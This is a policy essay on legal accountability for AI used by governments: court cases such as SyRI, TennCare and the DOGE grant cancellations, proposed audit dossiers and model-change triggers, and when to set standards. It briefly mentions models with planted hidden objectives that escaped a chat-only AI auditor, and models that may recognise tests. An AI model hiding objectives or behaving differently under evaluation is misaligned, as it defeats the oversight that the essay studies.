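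However, the court could read the legislation. The legislation allowed 17 categories of data and left room for deep learning, although the court accepted that the state was not using it at the time. The state had no duty to tell people individually that it had processed their data, or that a risk report about them could stay on file for two years. The court held that the legislation was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", violated the right to private life and had no binding effect. It ruled without learning whether SyRI flagged the wrong people, because finding that out would have required an audit.

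Two individuals joined the SyRI case, but the court declared their claims inadmissible because they could not show that SyRI had probably processed their data. Few people could have shown this, because there was no duty to notify those whose data was processed. The case went ahead because Dutch law lets interest groups sue on behalf of others.

In an American benefits case, the court looked more closely at how a system worked. In 2019 Tennessee introduced automated software called TEDS to decide who qualifies for TennCare, its part of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. People who lost their coverage brought a class action in 2020. StateScoop reports that in August 2024 a federal judge found that TEDS had failed to evaluate thousands of people properly because of system and data problems. According to the Network for Public Health Law, the court also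 found that the state had ended coverage without checking whether people qualified under another category, had sent misleading notices or none, and had denied people the chance to contest decisions.

According to the decision of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee (2024), the claimants wanted the state to restore coverage to everyone in the class who had lost it, until the state could reliably redetermine their eligibility. About four years after suing with the help of several legal organisations, they had a ruling that the state had broken the law, but not the order they wanted. Fierce Healthcare's *TennCare violated healthcare rights of Tennessee Medicaid beneficiaries, judge rules* reported that the decision on an injunction would come later, after mediation. Georgetown CCF's *Federal Judge in Tennessee Sides with Individuals Terminated from Medicaid* (2024) quotes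 the judge as writing that people should not need "luck, perseverance, or zealous lawyering" to get benefits the law gives them.

A 2026 case involved ChatGPT, a general-purpose model. In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants worth over $100 million. According to SDNY Blog, staff from DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office, had given ChatGPT brief descriptions of grants and asked whether each related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The administrative record, the file an agency gives a court to justify its action, was incomplete. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* reports that in December 2025 the court ordered the government to hand over internal DOGE data.

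The court therefore had emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge McMahon (2026) ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional protections of free speech and equal treatment, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reports that she permanently blocked them. McMahon rejected the government's description of ChatGPT as an "intermediary step" because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion.

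The prompt and the evidence of what staff did with the answers were enough to establish responsibility, without an explanation of how ChatGPT works internally. The case was easy in one respect, because the prompt itself contained the unlawful criterion. If staff had asked a neutral question and the model had treated some groups' projects worse, the court would have needed test results too.

### Rules drafted with AI

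People who challenge a regulation may never learn that an agency used AI to write it. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, July 2026) describes concerns that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. Former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn actions involving AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

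Litigants can challenge a rule on this ground only if they know that AI helped to draft it. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, writes that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings and that AI-generated text can pass undetected, in an article abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026).

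A litigant can read the proposed rule, the public comments, the agency's published reasons and its AI inventory. The inventory helps little because OMB lets agencies report the use of AI for first drafts collectively, as a common use of commercial AI. A company might learn that the agency has a drafting assistant, but not whether the assistant wrote the paragraph dismissing the company's comment. Courts also generally presume that officials have done their work properly, so a litigant can rarely get an agency's internal files on suspicion alone. The humanities groups got DOGE's data after the court found gaps in the official record.

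Dooling accepts that AI can legitimately help to write rules. Using it to correct grammar is harmless, but a court would want to know if no official had read the comments that a model summarised. Agencies could give courts much of the information they need by stating in each rule which system they used and for what. That might invite lawsuits over trivial uses, so a duty to disclose should cover only AI that analysed evidence or comments, or drafted the agency's reasons.

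### Caputo's dossier

Caputo's way out of the capability-accountability trap would require agencies to disclose much more than this. He makes three proposals, none of which is law yet. The first is a Model and System Dossier, which an agency would add to the administrative record whenever it adopts an AI system that it will rely on in making rules or deciding cases. The dossier has nine parts:

| Part | What the example agency would record |
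|---|---|
| Identity and role | The agent recommends, a caseworker decides, and how often caseworkers depart from the recommendation |
| Data | The sources of training data and claim files, with known gaps |
| Performance | Error rates, overall and by group |
| Stress tests | Attempts to make the agent fail, and what the agency did about the failures |
| Monitoring | How the agency detects drift, and what result triggers a review |
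| Explanations | What anyone can reconstruct about one decision, and how reliable that is |
| Change log | Every update, with the reason for it |
| Governance | Who owns the system and who may change it |
| Vendor limits | Audit rights, and anything the vendor keeps secret |

Much of this resembles the impact assessment OMB already requires. The main difference is that a claimant could use the dossier in court, for instance to argue that the agency never tested the agent on claims made through an interpreter. Caputo would require less detail for systems with lower stakes.

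If a vendor claims trade secrecy, the agency would have to say what is missing and why, and a court could let the challenger's experts see the missing material under a protective order. In the SyRI case, a similar arrangement might have let the court check the state's description without publishing the risk model.

### When an update needs fresh approval

The dossier describes a system at one moment, but vendors keep updating their models. Caputo's second proposal, the material-model-change trigger, determines which updates need more than an entry in the change log. He would look at an update's effects on outcomes, on the factors that drive them, on particular groups, and on the system's basic architecture. If the change is material, the agency would have to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected impact.

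Suppose the example agency has set its threshold in advance at two percentage points. It plans an update that would lower the approval rate from 62 to 59 percent, which means 30,000 fewer approvals a year. The change exceeds the threshold, so the agency must give notice. The update may still be an improvement, since the old version may have approved people who did not qualify, but the agency now has to show this.

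To find the effect before launch, the agency can run both versions on the same 2,000 old claims. Suppose 4 percent of the claims go from approved under the old version to refused under the new one, and 1 percent go from refused to approved. The approval rate then falls by three percentage points, with a margin of error of about one point at 95 percent confidence. Over a year, 40,000 people would lose an approval and 10,000 would gain one, so the net figure of 30,000 understates how many people the update affects.

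An update can also lower one group's approval rate without changing the overall rate. Suppose 20,000 claimants a year apply through an interpreter, and an update cuts their approval rate from 62 to 47 percent, so they lose 3,000 approvals. If the other 980,000 claimants gain 3,000, their rate rises by only 0.3 points and the overall rate stays at 62 percent. A threshold on the overall rate would miss this, but a two-point threshold for each group would catch it. As in other tests for unequal treatment, the agency would have to name the groups beforehand and sample them separately.

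Small updates can each stay below both thresholds but add up to a large change. If the agency compares each version only with the one before, 12 monthly updates could each lower the approval rate by half a point, for a total of six points, or 60,000 fewer approvals a year. The agency should therefore compare each version with the last one that went through the full process. The fifth update would then bring the total fall to 2.5 points and trigger a notice, and at most 20,000 approvals a year could be lost before that.

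The agency should also set a limit on how many recommendations an update can change in either direction. Caputo gives the example of a model that relied on work history before retraining and relies on medical evidence afterward. The number of approvals might stay the same while different people are approved, and claimants would need to send in different documents. A model that samples its answers will change some recommendations even without an update, so the agency must first measure how often the old version gives different recommendations for the same case.

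Somebody other than the agency should approve the threshold. At five points, the agency could cut 50,000 approvals a year without telling anyone.

Caputo leaves the legal consequence partly unsettled. He describes the duty as lighter than full notice and comment, the procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and answers the public's objections. But he argues that an update in effect amends the rule if it materially alters the standard, and should then go through the ordinary process for amendments. He needs that argument because the Supreme Court has barred judges from demanding notice and comment beyond what the statute requires. The example agency would want to know which process applies before it installs the update, and his test does not determine this.

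### Deference to audit

Under the third proposal, a court would review what the agency did rather than the model itself. It would ask whether the agency had produced the dossier, tested and monitored the system, logged its changes and obtained independent verification that it met the audit standards. If so, the court would presume that the technical parts of the agency's action were reasonable. A challenger could still win by showing a specific flaw, such as bias the tests missed, but not by simply asserting that AI is untrustworthy. An agency that skipped the audit would face more sceptical review.

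Caputo prefers this to asking agencies to explain each AI output to a judge, because an agency can give a convincing explanation whether or not the system works. That is a good reason, since models' explanations often omit factors that influenced their outputs.

But agencies can also learn to present an audit convincingly. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, Broughel (2026) argues that if agencies' incentives stay the same, AI may give them better-looking justifications instead of better decisions. In an introductory note to the essay, Caputo calls this "scrutability theater" and agrees that agencies need incentives to use AI well.

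The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes the same danger in company audits. Audit-washing means claiming credit for an inadequate audit that gives false assurance. In one example, Google submitted a privacy assessment suggesting perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against its services in several cases during the same period. Such assessments measure a company against its own goals. The dossier would have a similar weakness if the example agency could choose its own performance measures.

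Caputo answers that courts and legislators would define what an audit requires, and that anyone can test an audit against outcomes. If an audit reported that 2 percent of recommendations were wrong, but GAO rechecked a random sample of live claims and found 6 percent, the court should withdraw the presumption. This check would make audit-washing much riskier for the agency, provided GAO had the staff to do it.

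An agency might also shop for a lenient auditor. Suppose any one auditor has a 20 percent chance of passing a flawed system. If the agency hires three who judge independently and shows the court only the best report, the chance that at least one passes the system is 49 percent. Caputo concedes that auditors inside an agency may lack independence. He would add outside checks by GAO and inspectors general, and central review of high-impact systems, perhaps by the White House budget office. Review by that office would not reassure anyone worried about loyalty to the president. A simpler protection would be to have an outside body assign the auditor and to require the agency to disclose every audit it commissioned.

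An independent audit is not enough if the agency can ignore its findings. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit, and the final report in 2020 was highly critical. The company then said it would not make every change the auditors called for. A court should therefore grant the presumption only if the agency has fixed the serious faults its auditors found or has given good reasons for leaving them.

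The most important objection for claimants is that good average performance does not settle an individual case. If the example agency's system is right 98 percent of the time, it still makes 20,000 wrong recommendations a year. An audit showing that the agent nearly always looks up the right person does not show that it was right about the woman whose earnings it confused with someone else's. Caputo's presumption covers only the technical parts of an action, so it should not apply to the facts of her claim. She should be able to win with the log of that one search, without proving anything about the model.

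Claimants who allege a fault in the system itself would have a harder task. The people who applied through an interpreter would need figures for their group, and perhaps an expert to explain them. The dossier would help because the agency would have to report performance by group in it. Without that duty, finding a specific flaw could take years of litigation, as it did in Tennessee, and the presumption would mostly protect the agency.

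If they won, the court would have to choose a remedy. Caputo warns that setting aside every decision made with a flawed system could overwhelm an agency and leave people without a settled decision, including many whom the flaw did not affect. Reconsidering all 380,000 of the year's refusals, at an hour each, would take the example agency nearly 240 person-years. Reconsidering only the 10,600 refusals of claimants who used an interpreter would take under seven. The court could order the smaller review and bar the agency from using the new version for this group in the meantime. To carry out the order, the agency would need a record of which version handled each claim and which claimants had used an interpreter.

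## Whether to settle standards early

To make sure a court has such records, somebody has to require them while the system is new, before it has harmed anyone. Legislators can set requirements for each part of an audit now, while agents are changing quickly, or wait until people understand the technology better.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, reconstructs the argument. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know what those effects are while they can still change the technology. In its early years they can change it easily but don't know enough to say what to change. By the time the harm is plain, other technologies depend on the technology and "control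 has become costly and slow".

Collingridge gave the example of the car, whose design people could easily have changed in 1908, when nobody could foresee air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. The effects are now obvious, but change is very hard. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people put it into products, use it widely and organise their work around it.

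Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve this. He preferred decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo easily. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, argue that later writers neglect his other remedies, which include keeping several options open and managing how entrenched a technology becomes. For the example agency, these remedies would mean a contract it can leave and enough trained staff to decide claims without the agent.

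Croy objects that making correction easy costs money, and that early on nobody can tell how much is worth spending. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. But Croy also thinks people are more ignorant about some new technologies than others. The electric car was fairly new in 1990, yet people could forecast its effects far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast the petrol car's.

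Government AI is closer to the electric car, at least when it makes decisions about people. Genus and Stirling note that knowing about similar decisions can help people avoid big mistakes even when they know little about the particular technology. Officials learned from Robodebt, if not before, what a person needs to contest a debt, even though nobody can predict every fault of next year's agents.

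### Five arguments for settling them now

The simplest argument for settling standards early is that an agency cannot recover evidence it never recorded. This assumes that some facts about a decision exist only while the system is making it, that an auditor or claimant will need them, that agencies won't keep them unless required to, and that today's rule-makers can identify them. The last assumption is the weakest. A rule written in 2017 for models like Rotterdam's would probably have covered the inputs, the score and the model version, but not an agent's tool calls. Rule-makers can reduce this risk by requiring a complete record of what a system received and did, rather than a fixed list of fields. If they wait, each month without logs leaves the example agency with about 83,000 decisions that nobody can fully reconstruct.

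Cost is another reason to start early. Will quotes Joe Croghan of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which is building shared infrastructure for AI policies and data governance. If agencies don't do that now, Croghan said, "it'll be like herding cats". The argument assumes that a requirement will eventually be necessary, that an early version has a fair chance of being right, and that adding it later costs much more. Suppose it costs 1 unit to build in at the start and r units to add later. If the early version is right with probability p, and the agency otherwise has to redo the work at the later price, acting early costs 1 + (1 − p) × r on average. Waiting costs r. Acting early is therefore cheaper when

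p > 1/r.

If later changes cost five times as much, a requirement is worth setting early if it has a better than 20 percent chance of being right. If they cost 1.25 times as much, it needs a better than 80 percent chance. The assumption about later costs is the weakest because r has not been measured well for government AI. Natalie Buda Smith of the Library of Congress told the same event that AI is "more like a utility than a capital investment". If agencies can replace an AI tool as easily as they change an electricity supplier, r may be close to 1.

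A baseline, meaning a measurement from before a change, also has to come early. Suppose an audit finds that 5 percent of the example agency's decisions are wrong. If caseworkers were wrong 8 percent of the time before the AI arrived, the AI has prevented 30,000 wrong decisions a year. If they were wrong 3 percent of the time, it has added 20,000. OMB already requires impact assessments to compare a high-impact system's expected benefits with existing processes, but the comparison means little if the agency never measured those processes. The argument for measuring early depends on three assumptions: that the change matters as well as the current level, that nobody can reconstruct the old level later, and that the same measure will still make sense. The second assumption is the weakest for benefit claims, because experts can decide old files again if the agency has kept them. The third is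 weaker for an assistant whose users find new tasks every month.

The fourth argument is that people may agree more readily to limits on government AI while each party fears that the other will control it. Forethought makes a related point that any future government-run AI project would probably take shape in a crisis, when officials reach for existing plans. It therefore wants someone to prepare a template beforehand, with external audits and clauses that make powers expire. The fourth argument assumes that the parties don't know who will hold power, that this uncertainty makes them cautious, and that the rule will bind whoever wins. The first assumption is the weakest, because somebody always holds power already and may expect to keep it. Congress also sometimes agrees on limits only after an abuse. It passed its main law on foreign-intelligence surveillance after the Church Committee,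 a Senate inquiry, exposed misconduct by intelligence agencies. Even a rule that everyone accepts may not last if its legal form is weak. Forethought notes that only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, which the department could rescind at any time.

FAI's fifth argument is that once independent testing is established practice and developers take part, people will notice if the researchers are later shut out, and more of them will protest. FAI therefore wants researchers to start testing commercial models now, without waiting for Congress to create the evaluator it proposes. The argument assumes that testing becomes routine, that people would notice if it stopped, and that their protest would change something.

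The US inventories support the second assumption, because anyone who compares two years' forms can see that OMB dropped its question about AI acting without direct human involvement. The third assumption is the weakest, because the president removed inspectors general in January 2025 even though it was obvious that Congress had not been given the required notice.

### The arguments for waiting

Nobody yet knows how to measure an agent's work well. Rystrøm and colleagues found no benchmark that met all their criteria for government use. Forethought wants rules soon but considers current measures of qualities such as lawfulness and resistance to manipulation insufficient. Agencies also change what they use AI for. Croghan said that NIH had used it for personal productivity a year earlier and now focused on purpose-built applications. A test designed for the earlier use might reveal little about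 the later one. These are much weaker reasons to delay standards that measure outcomes. A wrongful refusal does the same harm whether a coded rule or an agent recommended it, so a limit on wrongful refusals could outlast several generations of technology, though a limit on the number of steps an agent may take probably could not.

Rules can also keep a poor method in use. Once a test is mandatory, vendors build products to pass it and agencies write it into contracts, so both have a reason to defend it. In the AuditBench experiment, an AI auditor that could only chat with the models missed the planted behaviour in nearly two thirds of runs. If a standard had required auditors to look for hidden objectives this way, most such models would have been certified, and officials who trusted the certificate might have dropped other checks. But without a standard, agencies would choose their own tests,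 some of them worse, and outsiders would find it harder to compare the results.

According to the "AI adoption gap" argument, companies adopt AI faster than the government does. As the gap widens, officials lose the ability to understand what companies and their AI systems are doing, or to respond in time. They also come to depend on vendors for expertise, which gives vendors influence over the people who are supposed to regulate them. Eventually a crisis forces agencies to automate in a hurry, when they have the least experience and the least time for testing. Strict standards could therefore make government AI more dangerous by delaying adoption until conditions are worse.

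In late 2024 there was good evidence of a gap in AI use. Only 12 percent of public-sector IT decision-makers surveyed by Amazon's cloud business said their organisation had adopted generative AI. The survey covered schools, charities and healthcare as well as federal agencies. Since then the largest federal agencies have given chatbots to large numbers of staff, so the gap in basic access has probably narrowed. The gap in deeper uses may remain, because an agency can hand out 10,000 accounts without changing how it works.

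The argument's weakest step is the claim that standards cause much of the delay. Agencies also lack technical staff, run old computer systems and buy software slowly. Clear rules can even speed adoption, because cautious officials tend to avoid anything they aren't sure is allowed. OPM wrote its hiring memo for this reason. The harm from delay also depends on how the system is used. If standards hold up a drafting assistant for a year, staff lose the time it would have saved and the experience of using it, but if they hold up a system that wrongly refuses benefits, some claimants are better off.

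Caputo's history gives a more general reason for caution. American administrative law kept adding procedures without removing earlier ones. By 1985 a major environmental regulation could require technical records, population-wide statistics, computer models, public comment, central review with a cost-benefit analysis, and review by the courts. Each requirement had a sensible purpose, but together they favoured organisations that could afford to follow every proceeding and sue. These organisations then defended the procedures they had learned to use. Caputo argues that this is the deeper reason the internet changed government so little. An agency that wanted to redesign its work had to change workflows fixed in regulations, get approval through the same slow channels, and expect lawsuits from anyone who lost out.

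The same could happen with AI standards. A large vendor might come to value a complicated test because smaller competitors cannot afford to take it. Caputo's own proposals would also add procedure, but he expects reusable audits to reduce the total burden. An audit that takes 1,825 expert hours works out to less than seven seconds per claim at the example agency. That is little time, but the total burden falls only if the audit replaces other procedures.

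### Two delays of sixteen months

The US government set its first government-wide rules for agencies' own AI fairly early. In March 2024, the director of OMB issued a memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), telling agencies to manage the risks. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to put safeguards in place, according to JD Supra, a legal news site, but most of the uses covered received extensions. The next president revoked an executive order on which the memo partly relied, and OMB replaced the memo in April 2025. The new deadline was 3 April 2026, sixteen months after the first.

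MeriTalk reported that the new memo closely followed the old one, although a fact sheet recast agencies' chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates". FedScoop noted that under both memos, agencies must end uses that do not meet the requirements. The new memo also merged two risk categories into one. Quinn Anex-Ries, who later criticised OPM's hiring memo, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that agencies would find the single category significantly easier to apply.

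One likely reason for this continuity is that both memos rest on the same two laws, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed before agencies had begun to adopt AI agents. The episode therefore supports putting lasting duties in statute early and leaving details to documents that officials can revise. It is much weaker evidence that early rules change what agencies do, because the extensions and the new deadline meant that many agencies had not yet had to comply. The revision also introduced new categories and questions, which made the two years' inventories hard to compare and so less useful as a baseline.

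EU lawmakers set the date when the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would apply before anyone had settled the methods for meeting them. Authorities presume that a high-risk system complies with the Act if it conforms to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, traces the delays. In May 2023, the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, after the duties for high-risk systems should already have applied.

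By then lawmakers had postponed those duties. The date for listed uses such as benefits moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products moved to 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the delay to late standards and guidance, countries' slowness in setting up the responsible authorities, and the risk that keeping the original date would significantly increase costs.

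This supports waiting on tests, because a company can hardly prove that it meets a standard that does not exist. But the lawmakers also postponed the basic duty to keep logs. If the example agency were in Europe and kept no logs until the law required them, it would lose the full record of about 1.3 million decisions made in those sixteen months.

Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU gained time without repairing the rules. That is largely fair, but the amendment did make some useful changes. Organisations that use high-risk systems may now process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect bias. Auditors need such data for comparisons like the one that exposed DUO's algorithm. The Commission also lost its power to impose a single template for monitoring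 plans and must instead publish a voluntary one, which leaves more room for better methods.

The delay also lets more systems qualify for an exemption, because a system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. For systems used by public authorities, the original Act ended that exemption in August 2030. An agency that launched a system in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for almost three years by not making major updates, even ones that would correct a fault.

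The Commission proposed to start the duties only after confirming that standards and other tools were available. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Agencies can plan for a fixed date, but the duties will then start even if the standards bodies haven't finished their work.

### Railway accounts

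American legislators and judges faced a similar choice with the railways. From 1887 the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railway commission in Caputo's history, could require annual reports and prescribe a uniform system of accounts. But Congress did not ban railways from keeping any other books, or give the commission's examiners access to the books, until the Hepburn Act of 1906. Uniform accounts and the right to inspect them let examiners compare one railway with another, and one year with the next.

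Settling the test of a fair rate early went much worse. In *Smyth v. Ames* (1898), the Supreme Court held that a railway was entitled to a fair return on the fair value of its property. Regulators and companies disagreed for decades about how to measure that value, partly because a railway is worth more if it is allowed to charge more. The Court abandoned the test in 1944.

The comparison with railways has limits. A railway could use the same ledger format for many years, but a log format designed for one agent may not suit another that delegates work to other agents. An accountant could read a ledger unaided, but no auditor could read a year of an agent's logs that way. The railways were also private companies under a government regulator, whereas the government writes the rules for its own AI and can more easily leave them unenforced.

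### Records now, tests on a schedule

These episodes suggest a compromise. Legislators would settle record-keeping, auditors' access and auditors' independence now, and leave tests and thresholds to be revised at fixed intervals. The cost formula supports this. An agency that adds logging late loses the earlier evidence, and one that seeks access after signing a contract may have to pay the vendor for it, so r is large. The basic needs are also well known, so p is high. By contrast, lowering the maximum rate of wrongful refusals from 5 to 4 percent costs about as much to write into policy in two years as it does today. The formula omits the harm to claimants during those two years, so the agency should still have a provisional limit from the start.

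M-25-21 already contains parts of such a schedule. OMB calls its safeguards an "initial baseline" and has agencies publish new compliance plans after any update and every two years until 2036. The council that coordinates the work ends after five years unless OMB's director extends it. Two years is a long time to keep the same test of agents, given how much NIH changed in one year. Auditors should be able to replace a test sooner if they can show that it no longer works, for example because new models recognise it as a test.

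Each revision also needs an overlap, in which auditors run the old and new tests on the same claims. If the old test finds errors in 5 percent of the claims and a stricter new one finds errors in 7 percent, the auditors know that the stricter test explains the rise. Without the overlap, the agency could not tell whether its system had become worse. Even if experts had to review the whole sample again, the overlap would take about one extra person-year per revision.

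Legislators must also decide what happens if nobody carries out the revision. If every requirement lapsed, an administration could remove protections by doing nothing, but outdated tests would pile up if they all continued. Legislators could let limits on outcomes such as wrongful refusals continue by default and let requirements to use particular methods lapse.

This arrangement largely answers the objection that nobody knows the right measures, since the measures can still be changed. It also answers part of the adoption-gap argument, provided the permanent duties apply only to high-impact uses and not to ordinary office assistants. An agency forced to automate in an emergency would be better off with a working log and a contract that gives auditors access. It would have to adopt both beforehand, because even a ready-made template needs approval, procurement and staff training. Some vendors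 may refuse to sell to agencies on these terms, and the adoption-gap argument still holds for their products.

Requiring agencies to keep records can still give false assurance. Rotterdam had a script for detecting bias and never ran it, and an agency could just as easily keep perfect logs that nobody reads. Any rule that requires records therefore also needs to require someone outside the agency to sample them.

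Access rights could also help a government influence models. FAI calls evaluation "dual-use" because officials with the access to check a model for hidden loyalties could also use it to shape the model's behaviour. Settling access rights early would increase this risk if the executive held them. The law could instead give them to an evaluator that answers to Congress and may test models but not request changes, though a later Congress could repeal that law.

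Caputo's concern about accumulation is the hardest to answer, because the compromise adds permanent duties and removes no existing ones. Legislators could offset some of the burden by abolishing any form whose answers an auditor can get from the logs. The example agency, for instance, would no longer have to describe in a text box how often caseworkers depart from the agent's recommendations. But each form has its defenders, and Caputo's history gives little reason to expect legislators to abolish many.
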